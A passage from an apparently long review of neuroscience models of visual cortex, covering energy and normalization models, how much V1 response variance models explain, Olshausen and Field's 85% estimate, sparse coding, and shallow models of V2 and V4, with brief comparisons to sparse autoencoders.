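$$r = (\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{x})^2 + (\mathbf{g}_2\cdot\mathbf{x})^2$$

The filters $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ have the same angle and stripe width, but their stripes are offset by a quarter of a cycle. For a grating at the preferred angle with strength $A$ and phase shift $\phi$, the two weighted sums are $A\cos\phi$ and $A\sin\phi$. Their squares add up to $A^2$ for every $\phi$, so the response depends on the grating's strength but not on the position of its stripes. Exchanging light and dark turns $\mathbf{x}$ into $-\mathbf{x}$, which changes the sign of both sums but leaves their squares the same.

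This is a subunit model with two subunits, each with a squaring nonlinearity.

### Spike-triggered covariance

In the energy model, a complex cell's spike-triggered average is zero because the cell responds equally to a noise pattern and its negative, which cancel in the average.

The filters do leave a trace in the spread of the patterns. A complex cell fires most when $\mathbf{g}_1\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is far from zero in either direction, so this number varies more among the patterns that precede spikes than among all the patterns shown. Spike-triggered covariance looks for directions in which the spread is unusual. The experimenter collects the patterns that preceded spikes and computes their covariance matrix, which for a long recording approaches

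$$C = \frac{E[r\,\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\mathsf{T}}]}{E[r]}$$

where $E$ denotes an average over all the patterns shown. The eigenvectors of $C$ are perpendicular directions in the space of patterns, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the spike-triggered patterns along its direction.

For the energy model, the eigenvalues are easy to work out. Let the noise be Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, and let $\mathbf{g}_1$ and $\mathbf{g}_2$ be perpendicular and of length 1. Write $u$ and $v$ for the two weighted sums. They are independent, with $E[u^2] = E[v^2] = 1$ and $E[u^4] = 3$, so the average response is 2. The variance along $\mathbf{g}_1$ among the spike-triggered patterns is

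$$\frac{E[(u^2+v^2)\,u^2]}{2} = \frac{3+1}{2} = 2$$

and the same holds for $\mathbf{g}_2$. Along a direction perpendicular to both filters, the weighted sum is independent of the response, and the variance stays at 1. Two eigenvalues of 2 therefore stand out from a background of ones, and their eigenvectors lie in the plane of the two filters.

The method identifies this plane but not the original pair, because any two perpendicular directions in the plane have the same variance. This ambiguity is harmless for the energy model, since every such pair gives the same sum of squares, but it matters for a cell with more subunits, where the eigenvectors can be mixtures of the subunits' filters. In real recordings the background eigenvalues also scatter around 1, so experimenters compare the measured eigenvalues with those computed from random spike times.

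Spike-triggered covariance found two such directions for most complex cells in the cat. Each looked like a simple cell's filter, and the two were about a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the energy model. Carandini and colleagues caution that this agreement is not very surprising, because the method is built to find quadratic relations. Artificial neural networks trained to imitate complex cells also tend to learn similar filters, which is somewhat more independent evidence.

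The recovered filters predicted a cat cell's preferred angle to within 3.6 degrees on average. On natural images, the model with these filters consistently performed better than one with a single linear filter, but for most complex cells its performance stayed far below the limit set by noise. The analysis found further directions in some monkey cells. Some increased firing, as if the cell combined several subunits at slightly different positions, and others suppressed it, mainly by dividing the response.

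### Normalization and the surround

Division also explains simple-cell responses that the LN model gets wrong. As a grating's contrast increases, the response levels off. A second grating at another angle, which evokes no response when shown alone, can reduce the response to the preferred grating. If the second grating's weighted sum is zero, adding it leaves the LN model's prediction unchanged, so the model cannot reproduce this reduction.

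David Heeger's normalization model of 1992 divides each neuron's drive by the combined drive of the neurons that cover the same part of the visual field. In a common form,

$$r_i = \frac{\max(0,\ \mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})^2}{\sigma^2 + \sum_j \max(0,\ \mathbf{k}_j\cdot\mathbf{x})^2}$$

where the constant $\sigma$ sets the contrast at which the response begins to level off. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a preferred grating that makes both the numerator and the sum in the denominator equal to 4. The response is $4/5$, or 0.8. Doubling the contrast multiplies the squares by four, but the response rises only to $16/17$, about 0.94. If instead a perpendicular grating adds 4 to the sum and nothing to the numerator, the response falls to $4/9$, about 0.44.

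Heeger attributed the suppression in his formula to neurons inhibiting one another. Some of the model's proponents later suggested a different mechanism, such as a weakening of the synapses that bring signals from the thalamus, but kept nearly the same formula.

Stimuli outside the classical receptive field, the region where a stimulus can drive the cell by itself, also change the cell's response. James Knierim and David Van Essen tested 122 cells and found that a textured background reduced the response to a central element by 34% on average. *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (Olshausen, 2004) uses this result as an example of the effect of context. Surrounding stimuli can also increase responses. Carandini and colleagues attribute surround effects to connections within V1 or signals from later visual areas, and say that no simple arithmetic rule yet describes them.

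### Scores on natural movies

These models grew out of experiments with gratings, bars and noise. David and Gallant (2005), in *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, tested how well the models predict responses under conditions closer to natural vision. They recorded 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques while the animals held their gaze still. Movies shown in each neuron's receptive field simulated the input it would receive as the eyes jump around a natural scene.

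They compared the LN model with a Fourier power model, which breaks each frame into gratings of every angle and stripe width. The model keeps each grating's strength and discards its position, then applies a linear filter to the strengths, followed by a threshold. Each strength is the sum of the squared outputs of two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, so the model is in effect a weighted sum of many energy models, with some weights allowed to be negative.

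For one simple cell, the LN model explained 29% of the variance and the Fourier power model 14%. For one complex cell, the LN model explained 3% and the Fourier power model 37%. The Fourier power model was significantly better than the LN model in 31 of the 72 neurons and significantly worse in 11.

| | LN model | Fourier power model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, as measured | 13% | 19% |
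| Corrected for noise and limited data | 21% | 40% |

David and Gallant call the corrected figures fractions of explainable variance. Their correction removes noise from the test responses and also estimates how well each model would do with unlimited fitting data. For the simple cell above, the Fourier power model explained 10% of the variance of a single trial. Removing the noise in the test data raised this to 18%, and extrapolating to unlimited fitting data raised it to 25%. The extrapolation is uncertain because accuracy was still rising when all the data were in use. The averages in the second row come from the 49 neurons with enough data for the extrapolation.

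Even so, adding a fixed nonlinear step before the filter nearly doubled the corrected score for the same neurons and stimulus. The remaining 60% must come from other nonlinearities, and David and Gallant suggest normalization, surround effects and nonlinear summation over time.

In their review, Carandini and colleagues estimate that the standard models explain about 80% of response variance in the retina and about 35% of explainable variance in V1. The retinal figure comes from responses to white noise, and the V1 figure from responses to natural movies. Retinal LN models are less accurate on natural scenes, so the difference in stimuli probably accounts for part of the gap. Carandini and colleagues also warn that studies of different stages use different stimuli, time scales and measures of success.

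The kind of error is better evidence that V1 is harder to model. In the thalamus, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing during a movie, and its errors are mainly in the size of the bursts. In V1, models miss some bursts and predict others that don't occur, which a single adjustment to the gain would not fix.

### The estimate that 85% was unexplained

Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued in 2005 that even these scores overstated the models' success, because physiologists had tested an unrepresentative sample of neurons. They estimated that experiments had adequately sampled a population that made up about 40% of V1 neurons, and for those neurons the models explained 30–40% of the response variance. They multiplied the two fractions to get 12–16%, which leaves about 85% of V1's function unexplained.

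The first fraction comes from how physiologists find neurons. Someone who lowers an electrode while showing bars or gratings will stop at cells that produce large, frequent spikes. Olshausen estimated that 5–10% of neurons are missed because their electrical signals are small, another 5–10% because they don't respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. The last estimate is based on the brain's energy use. Spikes take a lot of energy, and studies suggest that neurons in primate cortex fire less than about once a second on average, whereas many published recordings show higher rates even without a stimulus.

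Besides biased sampling, Olshausen and Field listed four problems: biased stimuli, biased theories, interdependence and context, and ecological deviance.

They used "biased stimuli" to mean the habit of testing neurons with spots, bars, gratings and noise. The responses of a nonlinear system to simple patterns don't determine its responses to combinations of them, and no experiment can cover every combination, since even an image patch of eight by eight pixels with 64 shades of grey has more than $10^{100}$ versions. *Animation of natural scene by virtual eye-movements evokes high precision* (Baudot, Levy and colleagues, 2013) supports the concern with recordings from inside V1 cells in anaesthetised cats. Most cells fired sparsely and reliably, with a precision of 10–20 milliseconds, only when a natural image moved as if the eyes were scanning it, and not in response to drifting gratings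 or dense noise.

Critics of biased theories complain that researchers tend to publish the cases a theory fits. Even the division of cells into simple and complex may partly reflect the tests used to classify them, since many cells fall between the two.

"Interdependence and context" refers to all of a V1 neuron's inputs from outside the thalamus. Thalamic fibres supply less than 5% of the excitatory input in layer IV, where most of them end. Much of the rest comes from other cortical neurons, and Olshausen cites a finding that ongoing activity in the surrounding population can account for 80% of the variance in one neuron's responses. This figure does not directly limit how much LN models can explain, because some of the surrounding activity is itself a response to the image, which a better model could predict. The part unrelated to the image counts as noise and is excluded from the explainable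 variance.

Ecological deviance is the name for the poor predictions on natural scenes described above, which supply the second fraction in the product.

The product is a rough estimate that depends heavily on the share of quiet neurons. Olshausen illustrates the sampling bias with exponential distributions of firing rates with means of 1 and 4 spikes per second. If electrodes miss every neuron that fires less than once a second, and there is no other bias, they miss $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%, of the population when the mean is 1 and 22% when it is 4. If models explain 35% of the variance in the remaining neurons, the unexplained share is 87% for a mean of 1 and 73% for a mean of 4.

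The calculation also counts every untested neuron as completely unexplained. If the models worked equally well on those neurons, 65% would be unexplained instead of 85%. The 30–40% figure for the sampled neurons seems to match explainable variance better than total variance, since David and Gallant's models captured only 13% and 19% of the total. Because the estimate combines known failures with missing tests, it is best read as a measure of how much physiologists had not yet shown.

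### Recording without hunting for responsive cells

Sampling bias, at least, can be tested experimentally. For *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, Köster and Olshausen (2013) inserted silicon probes with 32 recording sites through the full thickness of V1 in anaesthetised cats and analysed the recorded units without selecting for a response to bars or gratings. The cats were shown natural movies lasting 8–30 minutes. Five sessions yielded 103 units, some of which may combine the spikes of several neighbouring neurons.

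They fitted an LN model, a Fourier power model and a more flexible nonlinear model, a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which predicts a spike when a new stretch of movie resembles stretches in the training data that preceded spikes. They scored each model by the probability that it ranks a random moment with a spike above a random moment without one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1 only if the neuron responded identically to every repeat.

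The flexible model beat the LN model on 94 of the 103 units, though usually by a small margin, and most units stayed close to 0.5 under either model. In one session, the flexible model never explained more than 30% of the variance in the average response to a repeated clip. The Fourier power model did worse than the LN model, unlike in David and Gallant's macaques. Where the Fourier power model did beat the LN model, the flexible model usually did better still, which suggests that insensitivity to the position of the stripes was not those units' main nonlinearity.

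Köster and Olshausen also counted the units that scored above 0.6, a threshold they call arbitrary. These made up 44% of the units in layers II and III, 62% in layer IV, 29% in layer V and 8% in layer VI.

These layers are divisions of the cortex's thickness, which anatomists number from one to six from the surface inwards, and not stages of the visual hierarchy. V1 and V4 each have all six. Layer VI of V1 is no further along the ventral stream than layer IV, so the fall from 62% to 8% does not parallel a fall from early to late layers of a language model. If anything, the numbers fit the wiring within V1. Layer IV receives most of the input from the thalamus, so one would expect its responses to be the most linear.

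A low score could also mean that a unit barely responds to the movies. To distinguish this from a failure of the model, Köster and Olshausen showed a 30-second clip 60 times and used the average response to 59 repeats to predict the response to the remaining one. The deep layers were less responsive by this measure too. But the average generally predicted the spikes better than the models did, so the models were also missing real responses.

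Several features of the experiment limit what it can show about how V1 normally works. The cats were under anaesthesia, and the strength of their cortical responses varied over minutes. None of the models included normalization or a surround. The sample included only units that fired more than once a second, which excluded the quiet neurons on which most of Olshausen and Field's estimate of sampling bias depends.

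A much larger survey in mice supports the same conclusion. The Allen Institute's *These visual neurons don’t work the way scientists thought, study finds* describes recordings from nearly 60,000 neurons in the mouse visual system. Only a small minority behaved like the textbook cells, according to the headline of Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought*. Saskia de Vries, who led the study, thought the earlier work had correctly described a real but uncommon type of cell.

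### What the unexplained part consists of

Defenders of the standard model accept that its scores are low, but dispute that this shows a deep misunderstanding of V1. In Carandini and colleagues' review, David Tolhurst argued that the failure of a single linear filter did not mean that physiologists misunderstood the visual cortex, since they could already describe thresholds, normalization and energy-like summation in compact formulas. He saw no reason to think natural scenes made neurons behave fundamentally differently. Carandini and colleagues added that nobody had yet built a model with most of the known nonlinearities and tested it on natural movies. On this view, the model scores 40% because it is incomplete, and fitting the familiar operations better should raise the score.

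Critics expect little from such additions. In *Evidence for the intrinsically nonlinear nature of receptive fields in vision*, Bertalmío, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2020) note that the best figure for V1 had risen only from about 40% to about 50% in fifteen years, and that this gain took a deep neural network. They propose replacing the linear filter with a sum in which some inputs first pass through a nonlinear curve that shifts with the local average brightness. Their model reproduces, with fixed parameters, the puzzling observation that some V1 cells respond to darkness when stripes are wide and to light when they are narrow, whereas a linear filter would have to reverse its sign to do so.

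The two sides mean different things by "standard model". Bertalmío and colleagues include deep networks, because each unit in a deep network is still a linear filter followed by a nonlinearity. Their own sum can also be written in that form, but by their count it would need more than a million filters for a one-megapixel image. A defender of the standard model could accept this example and still say that the cortex uses filtering, rectification and division, in more stages than the early models had.

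Models with more internal structure have explained some of the remaining variance. In 2015 Brett Vintch, Anthony Movshon and Eero Simoncelli modeled the responses of macaque V1 cells using subunits that were copies of a shared filter at different positions. Sharing the filter greatly reduces the number of weights to estimate. Their model predicted held-out responses of both simple and complex cells better than the alternatives they tested.

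Antolík, Hofer and colleagues (2016), in *Model Constrained by Visual Hierarchy Improves Prediction of Neural Responses*, fitted groups of neighbouring neurons together. They imaged 260 neurons in mouse V1 while showing up to 1,800 natural images, and tested the model on 50 other images. In the model, about nine units with centre-and-ring filters like those of thalamic cells feed a small layer of units like simple cells, which feed the recorded neurons. All the neurons in a region share the first two layers. Among the less noisy neurons, this model explained 43% of the explainable variance, compared with 16% for an LN model and 30% for a model with a fixed bank of linear and nonlinear filters.

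The gain depended on fitting the neurons together as well as on the extra layer. When Antolík and colleagues fitted the same layered model to each neuron separately, its average correlation with the responses fell from 0.47 to 0.30, about the same as the LN model's 0.29. The recordings contained too little information about any one neuron to determine all the weights, and sharing the early layers across neurons compensated for this. Models with the right stages may therefore explain some of the variance that LN models miss in V1, if there is enough data to fit them.

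Antolík and colleagues do not treat the fitted units as real cells. Nine thalamic inputs are almost certainly too few for a region with more than a hundred neurons, and they think the number reflects how much detail their data could resolve. The middle-layer units, some of which had filters unlike those of any standard simple cell, more likely describe combinations of many neurons' activity.

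## Sparse coding as an account of visual cortex

Unlike the V1 models described so far, sparse coding learns its filters from photographs rather than neural recordings. Those filters still resemble the ones found in simple cells, which made sparse coding one of the best-known theories of V1. But a theory can produce the right filters without predicting how any neuron responds, and researchers who extended sparse coding to V2 and V4 mostly checked whether the model's features resembled those of real neurons, not whether it predicted their responses.

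### The objective

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, describe an image patch $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of dictionary elements $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i$. The coefficients $a_i$ change from image to image, while the elements stay the same. Their algorithm looks for elements and coefficients that minimise

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big|\mathbf{x}-\sum_i a_i\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\Big|^2 + \lambda\sum_i S(a_i)$$

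The squared term is the reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of a penalty $S$ on activity. Olshausen and Field tried $|a|$, $\log(1+a^2)$ and $-e^{-a^2}$ as penalties, with similar results. All three penalize a few large coefficients less than many small ones with the same sum of squares. For example, $(1, 1)$ and $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$ both have a sum of squares of 2, but the logarithmic penalty is about 1.39 for the first and 1.10 for the second.

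Earlier attempts had used principal component analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. Its elements spread across the whole patch, and most look unlike any known receptive field. They also stay the same if the photographs are scrambled in a way that destroys the edges but keeps the pairwise correlations. An edge is a relation among many pixels, and the sparsity penalty makes sparse coding sensitive to such relations.

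### Inference and learning

To find the coefficients for one image, the algorithm holds the dictionary fixed and moves each coefficient in the direction that reduces $E$:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = \boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} - \sum_j (\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\phi}_j)\,a_j - \lambda S'(a_i)$$

The term $\boldsymbol{\phi}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$ is the weighted sum of an LN model. The sum over $j$ subtracts what the active elements already account for, and the last term pulls the coefficient towards zero.

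If two elements of length 1 have a dot product of 0.8, and an image is identical to the first, then as plain filters they would output 1 and 0.8. With the penalty $0.1\,|a|$, the first coefficient settles at 0.9. This reduces the second element's input by $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$, from 0.8 to 0.08. That is less than the penalty of 0.1, so the second coefficient stays at zero even though its filter matches the image fairly well. This competition between elements to describe an image is called explaining away.

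A coefficient therefore depends on the rest of the dictionary as well as on its own filter. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) points out that this dependence makes the response to an image nonlinear when the dictionary has more elements than the input has dimensions, and suggests it as an explanation for the weak nonlinearities of simple cells. *Visual Nonclassical Receptive Field Effects Emerge from Sparse Coding* (Zhu and Rozell, 2013) reproduces a wide variety of surround effects with a single model of this kind. An SAE's encoder computes each feature in one step, without such a settling process.

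Learning happens more slowly. Once the coefficients have settled, the algorithm changes each element by

$$\Delta\boldsymbol{\phi}_i = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\big\rangle$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the reconstruction, $\eta$ is a small constant and the brackets denote an average over images. If the reconstruction leaves out the end of a bar, every element with a positive coefficient gains a little of that end. Olshausen and Field also rescaled the elements to keep the variance of every coefficient equal. Without some such rule, the algorithm could avoid the penalty by making the elements longer and the coefficients smaller.

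### What the algorithm learned from photographs

Olshausen and Field filtered ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest to balance coarse and fine detail, then trained 192 elements on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Most of the elements became small striped patterns, each at a particular angle, and together they covered the range of positions, angles and stripe widths. Each element responded to stripe widths spanning 1.1 octaves on average, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The elements were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells.

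The learned dictionary also allowed a sparser code than a random dictionary did. Kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are extreme, was 20 with the learned dictionary and 7 with the random one, at a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance.

Sparse coding predicts which filter shapes the population of V1 neurons should have, given the statistics of natural images. It doesn't predict which neuron has which filter, and Olshausen and Field did not use it to predict any neuron's response to any image. Correct filter shapes would not have been enough to predict responses, since even the LN filters that David and Gallant fitted directly to V1 neurons explained only 21% of the explainable variance.

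The filters are also weak evidence for sparse coding in particular. *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle* (2016) shows that sparse coding and several rival theories can be rewritten as one family of learning rules, in which a connection changes according to its input and a nonlinear function of the unit's output. A broad class of these rules produces oriented filters from natural images. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill ran a harder test in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (2013), using data from animals raised with six kinds of abnormal visual input. Three sparse coding models reproduced the observed changes in receptive fields about equally well. This supports the idea that filters adapt to the statistics of what an animal sees, but it doesn't show which learning rule they follow.

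### How closely the shapes match

Looking like a simple cell's filter is a loose standard, and Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, replaced it with measurements. He mapped simple cells in anaesthetised macaques, discarded about a third of the maps because the eyes might have moved, and kept 70. To each map he fitted a Gabor function, which is a grating that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. He then described each shape by two numbers:

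$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f$$

Here $f$ is the number of stripes per degree of visual angle, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the widths of the envelope across and along the stripes. Enlarging the whole receptive field leaves $n_x$ and $n_y$ unchanged. Both are near zero for a round blob, and $n_x$ is large for a field with many stripes.

Ringach compared cells in monkey V1 with filters from sparse coding and from independent component analysis, a related method that looks for statistically independent coefficients. Both methods produced filters with too many stripes and almost none of the blob-like fields that are common in the cells. He thought it premature to reject either theory, because the predicted shapes depend on how researchers prepare the images and on which measure of error they minimise.

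The choice of penalty mattered a good deal. In *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, Rehn and Sommer (2006) added a fixed penalty $\theta$ for each active unit, whatever its activity, so the total penalty was proportional to the number of active units (L0). Turning on a unit with activity $a$ can reduce the error term by at most $a^2/2$, so it can lower the total objective only if $|a|$ exceeds $\sqrt{2\theta}$. Nonzero activities of smaller magnitude therefore don't occur. The JumpReLU in a CLT leaves a similar gap.

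With this penalty, the model produced blobs, edge detectors and many-striped fields in proportions close to Ringach's data. Rehn and Sommer chose $\theta$ to best match the biological shapes, so the agreement is partly a result of tuning, but the older model still failed to match them when tuned the same way. Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, also found that penalties close to a count of active units suited V1 better than the absolute-value penalty. At equal sparsity, models with the absolute-value penalty needed ten times as many units to reconstruct images as well as the best alternative.

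Another objection was that neurons could not carry out the learning rule, because the error $\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ depends on every active unit and a synapse has no access to the activity of distant cells. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, trained 1,536 spiking units with rules that use only the activity on either side of a synapse and the synapse's current strength. They showed mathematically that these rules approximate the usual one when activity is sparse and uncorrelated. The model's filters covered the full range of macaque receptive field shapes. The comparison included only filters with a successful Gabor fit, 299 from the model and 116 of 250 from macaques, so it provides little evidence about cells with less regular receptive fields.

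### Using a sparse dictionary to predict V1 responses

A dictionary learned from photographs can also serve as the first layer of a model fitted to recordings. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues tested this in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization* (2021). Their data came from calcium imaging, in which a fluorescent protein signals neural activity, of the upper layers of V1 in two awake macaques. The macaques viewed up to 9,500 black-and-white patterns, including bars, curves, corners and crosses. Each neuron's model applied a set of small filters across the image, passed the results through a ReLU, kept the largest value in each neighbourhood and took a weighted sum. In some versions the researchers learned the filters from the neuron's responses, and in others they fixed the filters in advance and fitted only the weights.

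| First-layer filters | Source of the filters | Mean correlation, monkey A |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Gabor filters | fixed in advance | 0.377 |
| 24 Gabor filters and 3 centre-and-ring filters | fixed in advance | 0.395 |
| 4 filters | learned from the neuron's responses | 0.414 |
| 9 filters | learned from the neuron's responses | 0.448 |
| 24 filters from a sparse dictionary | learned from photographs | 0.453 |

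The sparse dictionary did as well as nine learned filters, with half as many parameters to fit. Its advantage over Gabor filters was largest for neurons that preferred complex patterns to simple bars or edges. For those neurons in monkey A, the average correlation was 0.408 with the dictionary and 0.319 with Gabor filters. For neurons tuned to orientation, the figures were 0.424 and 0.389.

This is better evidence than a resemblance between filters, because the dictionary improved predictions for particular neurons. But the model used the dictionary's filters without the inference step, so the experiment did not test whether V1 neurons compete as sparse coding requires. The stimuli were also artificial patterns, although the theory is about natural images. The dictionary and Gabor models both needed less data than the nine-filter model, so that advantage comes from fixing the filters in advance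 rather than from sparse coding.

### Sparse firing in V1

If V1 uses a sparse code, few of its neurons should respond strongly to any one image. Physiologists often measure this with

$$s = \frac{1-\big(\sum_i r_i/N\big)^2\big/\big(\sum_i r_i^2/N\big)}{1-1/N}$$

$s$ is the lifetime sparseness if the $r_i$ are one neuron's responses to $N$ images, and the population sparseness if they are the responses of $N$ neurons to one image. Four equal nonzero responses give $s=0$, and one nonzero response and three zeros give $s=1$. High lifetime sparseness does not guarantee high population sparseness, since selective neurons that all prefer the same images would be active together.

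In *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, Vinje and Gallant (2000) recorded from neurons in awake macaques during natural viewing and simulations of it. When the image extended beyond a neuron's classical receptive field, both kinds of sparseness rose and pairs of neurons became much less correlated. Competition between units would have this effect. Baudot and colleagues report a similar increase in sparseness in cats, but note that it may not extend to inhibitory cells.

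Estimates of how sparse V1 is seem to conflict. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) found that a typical natural image drove only about 0.5% of neurons above half their maximum response. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes visual neurons as "distributed rather than strongly sparse", citing work in which their spike counts follow a roughly exponential distribution.

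Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures of sparseness. An exponential distribution of responses has a moderate $s$ of 0.5. Among 2,000 responses drawn from it, the largest will be about 8.2 times the mean, and only $e^{-4.1}$, or 1.7%, will exceed half that maximum. A neuron can therefore respond above half its maximum to fewer than one image in fifty and still be only moderately sparse as measured by $s$. Tang and colleagues' figure is lower than 1.7%, so the measures don't account for the whole difference.

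No absolute level of sparseness can show that the cortex actively makes its activity sparse, because any selective neuron is silent most of the time. Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, therefore examined changes in sparseness. In a sparse coding model, sparseness rose as the model learned and fell when they weakened the connections between units. They expected sparseness in animals to rise with visual experience and fall under anaesthesia, which disrupts signals within the cortex more than signals arriving from the eye.

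Both predictions failed. In 15 ferrets aged from about 30 to 151 days, sparseness fell with age, with rank correlations between −0.65 and −0.79 depending on the measure. In three rats, sparseness rose as anaesthesia deepened. Anaesthesia lowers firing rates, which can change $s$ by itself, but a measure designed to be unaffected by shifts in firing rate rose too.

Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, replied that some sparse coding models also become less sparse as they learn. This weakens the argument from the ferret results but doesn't explain the rat results. The choice of species may also matter. Baudot and colleagues regarded the evidence for sparse firing as debatable in ferrets and weak in rodents, although Rentzeperis and colleagues cite later work in mice that recovered natural images from a small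 number of highly active V1 neurons. Berkes and colleagues' results count against the claim that V1 maximises sparseness, but V1 could still be fairly sparse for other reasons, or balance sparseness against other goals.

### Sparse models of V2 and V4

Olshausen and Field ended their 1996 paper by leaving the challenge of explaining the highly nonlinear responses of later visual areas. An obvious next step was to learn a second dictionary from the output of the first. Hoyer and Hyvärinen did this in *A multi-layer sparse coding network learns contour coding from natural images* (2002) and obtained units for contours. In 2007 Honglak Lee and colleagues trained a two-layer network with a sparsity penalty. Its second layer contained units for contours, corners and junctions, whose responses to angles resembled published measurements from V2.

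Bowren, Sanchez-Giraldo and Schwartz (2021), in *Inference via Sparse Coding in a Hierarchical Vision Model*, describe and modify a V2 model that Haruo Hosoya and Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2015. Its first stage is a fixed set of Gabor filters whose squared outputs combine as in the energy model, giving 1,296 values that resemble complex-cell responses. The model compresses these values to 100 numbers, then expands those to 800 V2 units. Hosoya and Hyvärinen learned the expansion with a form of independent component analysis, which produces sparse activity without explicitly optimising for sparsity. Their model captured some V2 properties.

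Bowren and colleagues replaced that step with sparse coding to control the sparsity directly. With a stronger sparsity penalty, more units represented curves and corners. The new model also came closer than the original to V2's sensitivity to texture, as measured by brain imaging in people, and it could fill in parts of an image that they had deleted partway through the computation. The original model was better at classifying textures, telling figures from backgrounds and judging the angle between two lines. Bowren and colleagues were more interested in these abilities than in fitting neurons, and they note that there is no consensus on which model best explains V2.

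*A sparse object coding scheme in area V4* (Carlson et al., 2011) found that V4 neurons tended to prefer sharply curved parts of an outline, whether they bulged outwards or inwards. A simulated population without a sparseness constraint preferred gentle curves. Strengthening the constraint shifted the simulated preferences towards sharp curves until they matched the recordings. One explanation is that sharp curves are uncommon, so units that respond to them are rarely active.

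Activity does not seem to become sparser along the visual pathway. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites two studies in which sparseness did not increase from V1 to V4. This contradicts any theory in which each area makes the code sparser than the last. Olshausen and Field's objective does not require such an increase, because a later area could apply the same penalty to different features and end up equally sparse.

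The accuracy of sparse coding beyond V1 is mostly unknown. The models have definite shortcomings, such as the conflict in V2 between matching texture sensitivity and classifying images, but the evidence above does not show that sparse coding fails beyond V1. The studies compared the models with V2 and V4 through the tuning of whole populations, and did not report how much of a recorded neuron's response to new images the models explain. LN models have such scores at several stages, which show their accuracy falling, but there is no comparable series for sparse coding.

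*Learning a Model of Shape Selectivity in V4 Cells* fits a network called SparseShape to recorded V4 responses, but the layers before the fitted one compute curvature with hand-designed formulas, so the network does not test a dictionary learned from images. A direct test would involve learning a second-layer dictionary from photographs, running the full inference step, fitting a weighted sum of the coefficients to each V2 neuron's responses, and scoring the predictions on new images. It would also need a control model of the same size with features from another source, as in Wu, Rockwell and colleagues' comparison in V1.

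Even a poor score in that test would be only indirect evidence about SAEs, because a second-layer dictionary receives simulated V1 output, whereas an SAE receives the actual activity of its layer. The dictionary would score poorly if the simulation left out something that V2 depends on.

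## Shallow models in V2, V4, inferotemporal and auditory cortex

To predict a neuron's firing beyond V1, physiologists usually pass the image through a fixed nonlinear step that imitates V1, then fit one weighted sum to the result. They have seldom tried using a single filter on the image. David and Gallant's Fourier power model, which captured 40% of the explainable variance in V1, has this two-step form. Such models are still shallow, because only the weighted sum is fitted to the neuron. Their scores are mostly lower beyond V1, but the experiments differ in almost every respect.

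### V2

In 2010 Ben Willmore, Ryan Prenger and Jack Gallant compared V2 with V1 using a model of this kind. About half of the V2 neurons were tuned similarly to V1 neurons. The rest were selective for more complex features, such as those in natural scenes, and differed from V1 neurons mainly in how strongly some features suppressed them. A weighted sum of V1-like outputs can represent this suppression with negative weights. Later models predicted new V2 responses better when they also responded to a feature at any of several positions.

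Freeman (2013) found a response preference in V2 that the Fourier power model cannot reproduce. For each of several texture photographs, the experiment used two sets of computer-made images. One set had many of the photograph's statistical properties. The other, spectrally matched noise, contained the same gratings at the same strengths but in scrambled positions. Most V2 cells fired more for the first set, while V1 cells showed little preference. The Fourier power model does not use the gratings' positions, so it predicts about the same average response to both sets, whatever its weights.

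Brain imaging in people lets researchers score models of V1 and later areas on the same scale, though each measurement covers a voxel, a small block of tissue containing many neurons. *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity* reports scores for a model that used Gabor filters and one that used features learned from images by sparse coding. The scores come from two people who viewed 120 test photographs.

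| | V1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor model: mean $R^2$ | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Gabor model: share of voxels included | 24% | 6% |
| Sparse-coding model: mean $R^2$ | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Sparse-coding model: share of voxels included | 28% | 11% |

The means include only voxels with an $R^2$ above 0.1, so they understate the decline. If every excluded voxel counted as zero, the Gabor model's mean would be 0.058 in V1 and 0.010 in V3, falling sixfold rather than by a third. The true change probably lies between the two. The values are also not corrected for noise, so weaker signals in V3 could account for some of the decline. The sparse-coding features did better in both areas, which is some evidence for them beyond V1, though for voxels, not single neurons.

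### V4

David, Hayden and Gallant (2006), in *Spectral receptive field properties explain shape selectivity in area V4*, applied the Fourier power approach to awake macaques viewing natural images. Their model is

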